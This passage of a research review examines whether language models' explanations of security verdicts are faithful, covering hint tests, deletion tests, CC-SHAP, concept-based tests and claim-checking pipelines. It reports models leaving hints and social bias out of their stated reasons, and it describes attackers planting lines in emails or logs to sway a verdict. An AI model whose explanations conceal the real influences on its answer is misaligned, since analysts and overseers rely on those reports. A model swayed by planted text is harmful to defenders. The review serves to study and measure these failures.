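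| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the favoured answer to the top of the list, because it influenced only 186 answers. By Claude's judgement, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

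The result depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model's reasoning could mention the opinion, include a plan to check it independently and then justify the same answer. The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, and Young suggests that more explicit hints partly explain the increase.

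Chance may also partly explain the low figure for the first hint. That hint moved 11% of answers to the option it favoured, while reordering the options moved 3%. If 3% would have moved anyway, then in more than a quarter of the 650 cases the hint had no influence to acknowledge.

Even so, Claude judges that the two hints models acknowledged least often resemble information that comes with many alerts. Like those hints, a severity rating or an earlier tool's verdict gives the model someone else's conclusion.

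Analysts may see only the final answer, where acknowledgements of the hint were much rarer than in the chain of thought. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer. A prompt that also asked for reasons might produce a smaller gap.

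*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. It also cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A chain of thought that works through an encoded script may therefore be better evidence of how the model reached its verdict than one that justifies an easy verdict on an email. Young's results don't cover the leading models of late 2026, which may disclose more or less than the models Young tested.

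### Keeping, removing and editing the evidence

Hints test whether an explanation omits a known influence. Deletion tests start from the evidence that the explanation cites. Let *x* be the full input, *E* the cited evidence and *y*(*x*) the verdict on *x*. There are three common tests:

- Sufficiency: keep only the cited evidence. The explanation passes if *y*(*E*) = *y*(*x*).
- Necessity: remove the cited evidence and keep everything else. The explanation passes if *y*(*x* without *E*) ≠ *y*(*x*).
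- Counterfactual: edit one item to produce *x*′. The edit succeeds if *y*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*).

In the phishing example, *E* would be the sender's address and the urgent wording. If the email also contained a misspelled link that was enough by itself to produce the same verdict, the cited cues could pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test. The explanation would be incomplete, but its stated reasons could still have contributed to the verdict.

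*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) applied all three tests to GPT-4o. The data were messages in Modbus, a protocol that carries measurements and commands between industrial machines. Software reduced each message to six fields: direction, function code (the requested operation), device number, length, time since the previous message and any error code. GPT-4o then classified each message as normal or critical, with about 98% accuracy on both datasets.

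In a separate call, GPT-4o received the fields and the verdict, copied out the fields that supported the verdict, and proposed one change that should reverse it. Kong and colleagues then reran the classifier on the altered inputs.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Cited fields appear word for word in the input | 100% |
| Verdict survives when only the cited fields remain | 95.64% |
| Verdict changes when the cited fields are removed | 73.15% |
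| The same, for critical verdicts | 95.27% |
| The same, for normal verdicts | 44.19% |
| Verdict changes after the model's own proposed edit | 23.43% |

The sufficiency and necessity percentages are consistent with a sample of 298 messages, with 169 critical verdicts and 129 normal ones. If that was the sample, removal reversed 161 of the critical verdicts and 57 of the normal ones. Industrial machines constantly repeat the same requests, so there may have been fewer than 298 distinct inputs.

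Kong and colleagues' tests also use the model's reported confidence, *s*. The sufficiency test adds the requirement that *s*(*E*) ≥ *s*(*x*) − ε, where ε is a tolerance. The necessity test can count a fall in confidence of at least ε as a pass even if the verdict stays the same. These scores are harder to interpret than changed verdicts because the model's confidence is uncalibrated and, if the verdict changes, the two scores may refer to opposite answers.

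### What six fields can show

The perfect score for quotation shows only that GPT-4o copied the fields accurately. The high necessity score for critical verdicts is better evidence, because it shows that those verdicts usually depended on something in the cited fields. But each message has only six fields, and the explanations often cited several. If one field determined the verdict, a random choice of three would include it half the time. A control that removed the same number of randomly chosen fields would make the results more convincing.

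The lower score for normal verdicts doesn't necessarily mean that those explanations are less faithful. A message can seem normal because nothing in it looks dangerous, and removing a few harmless fields doesn't change that. A normal verdict can also easily pass the sufficiency test, since a few harmless fields on their own still look harmless.

Deleting a field can also change the verdict simply by making the input look wrong. Under the classifier's instructions, any undefined or malformed function code was critical. If the explanation of a normal message cited the function code, deleting the code could produce a critical verdict because it was missing. The explanation would then pass the test even if the original value had mattered little. Replacing the value with another ordinary one would be a fairer test of its importance.

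A separate call produced the explanation after the classifier had fixed its verdict, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. Both calls used the same model, which could recognise likely reasons from the fields without any record of how the first call had reached its answer. A person or a simple program that chose the same fields would get the same score on the test. The result therefore isn't evidence of self-knowledge, though the explanation could still be faithful, since the cited fields may have determined the verdict. *MARS* (2026) reverses the order by computing a malware score from the model's stated claims.

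The proposed edits worked far less often than removal, partly because an edit changed only one field while removal could take out several. A model may also identify which fields matter without being able to work out how far they have to change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in seven models that predicted outcomes from a few facts, such as a person's age and education. When asked for any change that would reverse a prediction about income, the models suggested one that worked 97% of the time on average. This fell to 36% when they were asked for the smallest such change.

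The suggestions that worked were often extreme. To get a higher house-price prediction, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such an answer reverses the verdict but gives little information about what made the difference. An analyst should therefore not assume that an alert would have been harmless "if the function code had been 3" without running the model on that version.

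The same tests would be harder to apply to a long log, where a suspicious address might appear in 50 lines. Deleting only the line the explanation cites would leave 49 others, so the verdict would probably stay the same even if the address had caused it. The researchers would have to remove every occurrence of the address, along with any other line that revealed the same fact.

### The words behind the verdict and the explanation

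Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure, CC-SHAP, that compares the words that drive the verdict with those that drive the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the inputs that contributed to it. Software hides random selections of words and measures how much the probability of the verdict changes when one more word becomes visible. The average change for word *j* is its contribution, φ<sub>*j*</sub>. The software then divides it by the total size of all contributions:

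*c*<sub>*j*</sub> = φ<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |φ<sub>*i*</sub>|

CC-SHAP calculates how much each input word contributes to the verdict, then how much each contributes to the words of the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between these two lists of contributions. It is 1 when the lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they point in opposite directions. For example, if "urgent", "bank" and "survey" contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the verdict but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is about 0.46.

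Kuikel and colleagues adapted the measure to phishing and applied it to three models on 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones:

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Phishing recognised | Legitimate recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.966 | 0.978 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 0.955 | 0.974 | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.123 | 0.192 | 80% | 95% |

The Llama models were highly consistent, in that the words behind their verdicts largely matched those behind their explanations, but they missed most of the phishing. Wizard 7B had much less overlap and recognised 16 of the 20 phishing emails. A more consistent model can therefore be less accurate, although three small, old models and 40 emails are too little evidence to tell how often this happens.

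Llama 7B, for example, wrongly called the Chase email legitimate, yet it had the highest CC-SHAP consistency score of the three models, 0.991. Its explanation cited the subject line about an urgent survey and the name Chase Bank as signs that the email was genuine. Llama 8B and Wizard 7B correctly called it phishing but scored 0.900 and 0.285. A filter that accepted only highly consistent explanations would have kept the wrong answer and might have rejected Wizard 7B's correct one.

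Even high consistency doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. The verdict and the explanation can depend on the same words but use them differently. For example, "urgent" might raise the probability of "phishing" while the explanation presents the urgency as normal. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency rather than a direct measure of faithfulness, though they regard it as closer to the model's workings than tests that only compare outputs.

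The size of the scores is also hard to interpret. In three of Parcalabescu and Frank's language tasks, the basic Llama 2 7B model scored between −0.16 and 0.09. Kuikel and colleagues used the same model and got nearly 1, but they used different inputs and prompts and changed how the software samples and hides words. Without a test of both versions of the software on the same emails, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the model's behaviour and how much from the measurement.

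CC-SHAP also requires running the model many times and reading its output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Parcalabescu and Frank's version took about four minutes per example, too long for a SOC to use on every alert.

### Concepts instead of words

Hiding single words can break a sentence, and people usually explain decisions in terms of larger ideas, such as "the sender looks suspicious". *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whole concepts. A helper model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The model under test answers each version many times, and the researchers compare two quantities for each concept.

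The causal effect measures how much changing the concept alters the distribution of answers. For a concept *C*, it is

CE(*C*) = average of KL(answers after changing *C*, original answers),

where KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero if they are identical. Suppose a model calls an email phishing in 90% of runs, but in only 50% after the sender's address changes. The effect of the address is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

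The explanation-implied effect, EE(*C*), is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and changed versions. Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between the two quantities across all concepts. It is high when explanations often mention the concepts that matter and rarely mention the others.

One question from the study describes two volunteers at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. A low-income man asks for help with measurements, while a rich man checks the oven. GPT-4o usually declined to choose, and its explanations gave the ambiguous behaviour as the reason. The measured effects were different:

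| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

When the researchers left out any mention of the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had made it more cautious, probably because of safety training, but its explanations never included this reason.

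The correlation for these three rows alone is −0.5. Three concepts are too few for a reliable estimate, so Matton and colleagues combine information from similar questions, which changes the score to −0.34. The score for a single question is still very uncertain, with a 90% range from −0.92 to 0.28. The table is more useful because it shows which influence the explanations omitted.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 social-bias questions and 30 medical ones. Overall scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 for social bias and from 0.30 to 0.50 for medicine. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both sets, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Despite its higher scores, GPT-3.5 more often made a harmful kind of omission, giving explanations that concealed social bias.

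A SOC could use the method to change an email's sender, links or tone while keeping the text natural, but it would have to change related details together. If the sender's address and the link both point to the same false domain, changing only one may not affect the verdict, because the other still shows that domain. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem with correlated concepts. Their results come from questions with short contexts, so they don't establish how faithful explanations of security alerts are.

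### The dispute over the tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations language models give of their own answers. Most of these tests change the input and compare the results. Herrewijnen and colleagues say these tests rely on the assumptions that similar inputs should produce similar decisions if the reasoning is similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently.

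Language models violate these assumptions. They can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change an answer. They may also ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. For example, a model may still label a review positive after someone has removed every positive word. Rewritten text can contain patterns that a model recognises, and damaged text can make it refuse to answer.

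Different tests give very different results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 models. For Llama 2 7B on one language task, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed, depending on the test. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness also depends on the model and the dataset, so a result for six-field Modbus messages may not hold for phishing emails.

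But some of the objections are reasons to improve the experiments rather than abandon them. Repeated runs can show how much answers vary by chance, and harmless edits can show how sensitive the model is to wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that if an answer stays the same after its cited reasons are removed, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. They want researchers to judge explanations by whether they help people make good decisions, but they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to test faithfulness.

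Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make the narrower objection to hint tests that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced them with three dots. For one small model, up to 60% of the answers changed, so the written reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. In a SOC, a "high" severity rating might lead a model to look harder for suspicious details, and those details might produce the verdict.

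Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in *k* would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached about 90% at *k* = 16 for Google's small Gemma 3 4B. They see this as a sign that many omissions reflect compression. But if every explanation had the same chance *p* of mentioning the hint, *p* would be only about 13% (from 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup> = 0.9), so an analyst who reads one explanation would usually miss the hint's influence. Generating more explanations made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

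*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the best reply to the broader criticism, although it appeared a few months earlier. It tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. It compares real records that differ in no more than two features, taken from seven datasets on subjects such as health and income. This method avoids the broken inputs that deletion tests create and allows features to interact.

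A predictor, which is another language model, sees the original case and verdict and then guesses the verdict on the similar case. It makes one guess with the explanation and one without. If *A* is its accuracy without the explanation and *B* its accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, meaning the predictor makes 30% fewer errors.

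Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also worked better than those a different model wrote for the same answer. Chance variation between runs limited the scores but didn't account for most of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was about 36%, while a perfect predictor of its usual answers would have reached 78%.

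This is good evidence that explanations often contain real information about how a model decides, but most of that information doesn't seem to require self-knowledge. For the leading GPT-5 models, their own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, and explanations from other model families gave 31.7%. The difference was even smaller for the other families. Models may use similar criteria, so that any sensible explanation of an answer helps to predict the next one.

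The average also includes some seriously misleading explanations. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight towards four men, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve, although the principle should have applied equally.

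Mayne, Kang and colleagues didn't test security alerts, and their records weren't written to deceive the models. An attacker writing a phishing email, however, could try to deceive the model with a line such as "This message has passed a security scan". That line might produce the verdict "legitimate" while the explanation cites only the polite tone and the familiar company name. To detect this, a SOC would have to suspect that the line mattered and run the model again without it.

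## Checks that tie statements to evidence

Software can compare each statement in an explanation with the evidence and catch many invented values, wrong labels and unsupported claims before an analyst acts on them. This comparison doesn't test whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. Rerunning the model with altered input can test this, but a SOC can't do that for every alert.

### A checking procedure in six steps

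The table applies six checks to the FIN-14 alert. Each one catches some errors and lets others through.

| Step | Error it catches | Error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the explanation into atomic claims | A false detail in a mostly true sentence becomes a claim of its own | The missing fallback address, because an omission produces no claim |
| 2. Validate the format of each value | "N/A" or 203.0.113.450 in an address field | `update32.exe`, which is a valid file name |
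| 3. Look up catalogue identifiers | T1059.999, which doesn't exist | CVE-2017-11882, which exists but has no support in this case |
| 4. Search the evidence for each value | `update32.exe`, because the evidence has `update23.exe` | The hash of PowerShell itself, reported as malicious |
| 5. Require a pointer to the supporting record | The registry change, for which there is no record | The CVE claim, with a pointer to Sysmon event 1 |
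| 6. Judge whether that record supports the claim | The CVE claim, because event 1 shows Word as the parent program | "Malicious because Word launched PowerShell", which is true but wasn't the reason |

Splitting the text into statements and judging whether the evidence supports them usually require a language model, while ordinary code can do the rest. *SOCpilot* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a second model to check whether incident-response plans proposed by models follow an organisation's policy. The rules give the same result every time and leave a record that an auditor can follow.

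A format check is quick but misses fabricated indicators that are well formed. It would accept the address 192.168.17.101, which appears often in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, and only a search of the code would reject it. Catalogue lookups work best when they check a technique's number and name together. Putting the list of techniques in the prompt prevents some mismatches, as the Linux tests showed, but the lookup is still needed.

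The search of the evidence has to compare whole values, because 203.0.113.4 occurs inside 203.0.113.45. It also has to decode Base64 and recognise addresses written as 203[.]0[.]113[.]45, a common way to prevent accidental clicks, or it will reject correct values. When searching for foreign addresses, *Beyond the Syntax* also accepted standard placeholders, such as the one for an organisation's own network.

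Even a careful search can't establish what a value means. Kim and colleagues distinguish wrong indicators that distort a real one, strings that are in the script but aren't indicators, and values with no trace in the script. A search rejects distorted and untraceable values but accepts any string in the script. In an example from *CyberThreat-Eval*, a model reported a commit ID, which identifies one saved change to a program's source code, as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. Commit IDs are commonly SHA-1 hashes, so the value passes both the format check and the search.

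A pointer helps because it shows which record the model relied on. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a check for claims about an AI agent's recorded actions. Each claim can cite several locations, and software fetches the cited material again instead of trusting the model's account of it. The software then checks whether an event is present, two events happened in the stated order, or a stored value equals the stated one. To confirm that the agent did not use a tool, the software searches all the recorded tool calls, since no single record could show this.

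A separate model call then checks whether the source supports the claim. The call includes only the claim and the cited material, not the earlier conversation, so the investigating model's argument can't affect the result.

### What happens to claims that fail

*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) describes a system that splits an incident report into atomic claims, matches them against the evidence, and has the model rewrite the report if fewer than 80% of the claims match. The share of unsupported claims was 32% for the plain model, 14% for the system without this final check, and 8% for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the system, such as arranging the evidence in fixed fields and instructing the model to stay within it.

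The 80% threshold lets false claims through. The paper's example report passes with a score of 0.83. A report with one unsupported claim among six would get the same score, and the analyst would have no warning about that claim. Removing or marking each claim that fails would be safer.

The improvement is hard to interpret. The same score triggers rewrites and measures the result, so any flaw in the matching affects both. When a simple template copied fields from the evidence, 28% of its claims were scored as unsupported, which suggests that the matching rejects some correct statements. Some of the evidence is also output from other models, such as an estimate that the attacker is probably moving between machines. If that estimate is wrong, a report that repeats it still passes. The language model was Llama 2 13B, from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

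### What retrieval and query tools supply

These checks can only use evidence that the system has collected. Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, tested a system that collects this evidence from network and login records. Predefined queries filter the logs and group similar events into short summaries. For each question, the software retrieves the seven summaries closest in meaning, and the model must answer with specific evidence or state that the data don't contain the answer.

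In one of their cases, which had 3,694 log entries, intrusion alerts pointed to the internal address 10.1.17.215 but did not include a username. Login records linked the address to an account called shutchenson, and web records showed that the machine had downloaded a PowerShell script. A model given summaries of all three sources could connect the account to the attack through the shared address.

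Across 17 malware cases and 129 questions, average recall ranged from 64% for GPT-5-mini to 94% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the case with 3,694 entries, the researchers also gave six models as many raw logs as would fit in the input, starting with the earliest. The inputs held 0.6% to 4.3% of the entries, and the models missed all of the attacker's servers and domains. Their recall was 38% to 50%, compared with 56% to 100% with retrieval.

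Starting with the earliest log entries is a weak alternative, so this comparison mainly shows that some method of selecting logs is needed. Cadet and colleagues also developed their queries on the same kinds of attack they tested, which probably raised the scores. Results on an unfamiliar attack could be considerably lower.

Extra wrong answers also don't lower recall. When asked which outside addresses might control an infected machine, GPT-5.2 listed seven, including the infected machine's own address and several that belonged to ordinary services. The right server was on the list, so recall was perfect, but precision was 1/7. All seven addresses were in the evidence, so a text search would not have flagged the six wrong ones.

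Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a larger improvement from query tools, based on the paper *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment gave four small or older models a vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and a summary of the network logs from an attacked web server. None of the models called the activity malicious in any of 100 runs.

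The researchers then added their workflow of queries and summaries, which also searches the text logs for keywords and can run a second round before the verdict. With this workflow, the models recognised the attack in 93% of runs on average.

The workflow could query the logs, while the models on their own saw only event counts and the most frequent alerts and addresses, so much of the gain probably came from the additional evidence. Help Net Security, however, reported that the models had the same data in both conditions and attributed the difference almost entirely to the structure around them. "Uncertain" was a sensible answer for models that saw only the summary, and they gave it in 66% of those runs. The paper's text describes all the failures as "benign" verdicts, but its results show that only 34% were.

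The workflow was less successful with harmless activity. It cleared the harmless logs in 57% of runs, and GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" all 100 times. The workflow raised a false alarm in only two of 400 runs. However, all the runs used the same two half-hour extracts from one server, so they measure how consistently the models handled two cases more than how accurate they would be on many.

One of the printed summaries also contains an error that a text search can't catch. It correctly reports 286 failed logins from 127.0.0.1, but it also lists that address as an indicator. Every computer uses 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself, so the address can't identify the attacker.

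### Wrong documents, blind spots and failed queries

Tools that supply evidence can also introduce errors. In the wrong-record experiment, models drew on the description of an unrelated vulnerability about as much as on the correct one. A claim based on such a record could pass the last two checks, because it points to a record that supports it. The software should also confirm that the record concerns the same vulnerability, machine and time as the claim.

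When Cadet and colleagues supplied one summary instead of seven, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to answer that it had found nothing, while the GPT models answered from the evidence they had. The GPT models had slightly higher recall (44% to 46%, against Claude's 39%), but Claude's caution may still have been better for an analyst.

A query can also filter out the decisive event. In a simulated attack on a company network, the two best models found 25 of the 26 steps, and both missed the last one because a filter on login records had excluded it. In another case, the attacker had stored the malware on a Google service, so the usual filter for harmless Google traffic would have removed the source of the infection. The researchers noticed and rewrote the filter. Checking the explanation against the filtered data wouldn't have revealed the missing event.

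Failed queries need their own status. The controller in *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) directs small models through an investigation. It records a temporary server error without counting it as evidence, and it can repeat the query. If the incident changes, earlier observations stay in the record but can no longer support a verdict.

The controller keeps a list of possible causes and updates their probabilities after each query. In one example, an alert reports a spike in failed logins and web errors, and nine possible causes start at 11% each. Two queries return normal results, which leaves three main candidates at about 33% each. A third query finds an administration page open to the internet without a password, and the probability of that cause rises to 97%. The controller accepts a verdict only if its cause has reached at least 80% and the verdict cites a current observation that made the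 cause more likely.

Without this record of causes and evidence, two larger models, Qwen2.5 32B and 72B, gave invalid citations 22% and 31% of the time, respectively, and dismissed 25% and 37% of the incidents that needed action as benign. The rule prevents invalid citations, but it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because the real cause may be missing from the list or the probabilities may be wrong. Liu and Wang's simulated alerts were unusually easy to settle, since each cause left a trace that no other cause could produce. The controller completed 92% of cases without a language model.

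When a search stalls, *SherAgent* loosens the query or follows another branch. If no branches remain, it records a failure so that the explanation can report it. Attackers can write text into the logs that a model reads, for example in a browser name or a command line.

### How reliable model judges are

Judging whether a record supports a claim is the hardest step to automate. Das and colleagues tested four open-weight models on this task, using 25 threat reports that two researchers had already checked. The models judged whether ATT&CK labels, types of item (such as "malware" or "tool") and relationships (such as "this group uses this malware") were supported, partially supported or unsupported. The reference was the researchers' agreed judgement. The agreement figures are weighted kappas:

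| What the judge checks | Two researchers, before discussion | Qwen3.6 27B and the reference | Other three models and the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK label | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.66–0.70 |
| Type of item | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.26–0.42 |
| Relationship | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.25–0.47 |

Qwen3.6's 0.80 for ATT&CK labels comes from comparing its labels with a settled answer, while the researchers' 0.67 comes from comparing two independent first opinions. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that Qwen3.6 judges better than people do.

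The relationship scores matter most for alert explanations, which consist largely of statements that connect things, such as one program starting another or a file coming from an address. Qwen3.6 matched the reference on 84% of relationships, but its kappa was only 0.35. Each researcher had marked 81% or 82% of the relationships as supported, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with either of them almost as often.

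Das and colleagues then repeated the test on the corrected data, which no longer contained unsupported items. The models wrongly rejected 0.6% to 15.5% of items, depending on the model and task. This test measures only false alarms, but a SOC also needs to know how many unsupported claims a judge would accept. The human check of the AsmRAG audit left much the same question unanswered.

Correlation with human scores can also fail to show that a judge model is too lenient. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) uses this measure to compare models with human raters on 755 items from 50 SOC reports, scored on a five-point scale. Correlation shows whether a judge ranks items as people do. If the judge scored every item one point higher than the human raters, the correlation would still be perfect, but a cut-off based on its scores would let more bad reports through.

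Errors are harder to catch when the same model writes an explanation and checks it. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are wrong and a checker misses 20% of wrong claims. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, 2% of all claims are wrong but pass the check. Suppose instead that half of the wrong claims come from an error that the checker also makes, such as treating high port numbers as suspicious. The checker accepts all of those and misses 20% of the others, so the share of all claims that are wrong but pass rises to 6%.

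Running the check in a separate call, without the earlier conversation, keeps the writer's argument from influencing the result, but the same model can still repeat errors it learned in training. A judge model from another developer should share fewer of these errors, but probably still some. Fixed rules avoid this problem wherever a rule can settle the question.

### A formula in place of the model's verdict

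A claim may be supported by evidence and still have had no influence on the verdict. *MARS* ties the verdict to the claims by using a fixed formula, instead of the model, to compute it. The model reads information extracted from a program file and lists claims about it, each with one of 11 categories and a severity from 1 to 5. The formula then computes the verdict from these categories and severities.

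Each category has a weight *w*, and severities 1 to 5 have multipliers *m* of 0.55, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The score is

*S* = sum of *w* × *m* over all claims.

A program counts as benign if *S* is below a threshold *t*, suspicious from *t* up to 2*t*, and malicious from 2*t* upwards. The researcher chose *t* separately for each model, using 197 programs outside the main test.

The main test covered 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. Six models classified each program directly and also listed claims for the formula, from the same evidence. A malicious program counted as correctly classified if the verdict was either "suspicious" or "malicious". These are the results for programs on which both methods gave a usable answer:

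| Model | Direct verdict | Claims and formula | Difference in points (unrounded data) | Threshold *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 | 6.100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 | 2.675 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 | 3.025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 | 1.750 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 | 2.100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 2.575 |

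Direct classification was more accurate than classification with claims for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 points. An older model, Gemma3-27B, did 16.3 points better with claims because its direct verdicts flagged many harmless programs. It wasn't among the six because its provider had withdrawn it.

Direct classification kept a lead of 2.2 to 16.1 points in balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on harmless and malicious programs, even when the study chose each threshold using the correct answers for the test programs, so poorly chosen thresholds don't explain the gap. One likely weakness is that the formula adds up claims without accounting for how they fit together. Three claims about ordinary capabilities, each of severity 3, give a combined score of 3.0, which is enough for an alert with four of the six models. A model can also raise the score by splitting one behaviour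 into two claims.

The accuracy figures aren't good evidence that the models understood what the programs do, because a simple classifier given only the processor type each program was built for reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on Windows programs and 84% on Linux programs. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable, because both used the same evidence and direct classification still did better on average among programs built for the same processor type.

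An invented program shows how the formula works:

| Claim | Weight | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious API use, severity 4 | 2.2 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Possible persistence, severity 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Benign indicator, severity 3 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.50 |
| Total | | | 3.25 |

An API is a set of functions that a program can call, such as those built into Windows. A score of 3.25 counts as benign under Gemini's threshold but suspicious under the other five.

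Suppose the model adds a false claim about cryptography, also of severity 3. At the listed weight of 8.0, the claim raises the total by 8 points to 11.25. The verdict becomes suspicious for Gemini and malicious for the other five models.

The listed weight of 8.0 may be a decimal error for 0.8. At 8.0, even a cryptography claim of severity 1 would add 4.4 points, enough on its own for an alert with five of the six models. Many ordinary programs use cryptography or encoding, yet the formula correctly cleared 97% of the harmless Linux programs on average. The false claim counts in full at either weight, but with 0.8 the total would be 4.05, and only the Qwen3.5 verdict would change, from suspicious to malicious.

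An analyst can trace the score to that claim, delete it and recalculate the verdict without running the model again. The study reproduced all 9,456 of its stored verdicts by recalculating them, including those from two withdrawn models. However, a different version of the formula gave the same label for the same claims in only 49.5% of cases.

Running the model again can also change the claims that go into the fixed formula, so only the calculation is repeatable. In a smaller test with ten runs per program, direct classification gave more consistent decisions than the formula-based method about whether to raise an alert, for every model and file type tested.

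The claims' categories and severities are faithful reasons for the verdict because they determine it, but the claims' wording is not. "The program encrypts stolen documents" and "the program encrypts its settings" would contribute equally to the verdict if they had the same category and severity, so an analyst could read a false account of the program's behaviour next to a correctly calculated score.

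MARS can also ask a model to mark each claim as supported, plausible or unsupported, but the tested formula doesn't use these marks. The version intended for regular use gives plausible claims less weight and drops unsupported ones. That could remove the false cryptography claim if the checking model marks it as unsupported. The study didn't test this version's support check, and the models that wrote and checked the claims came from the same family.
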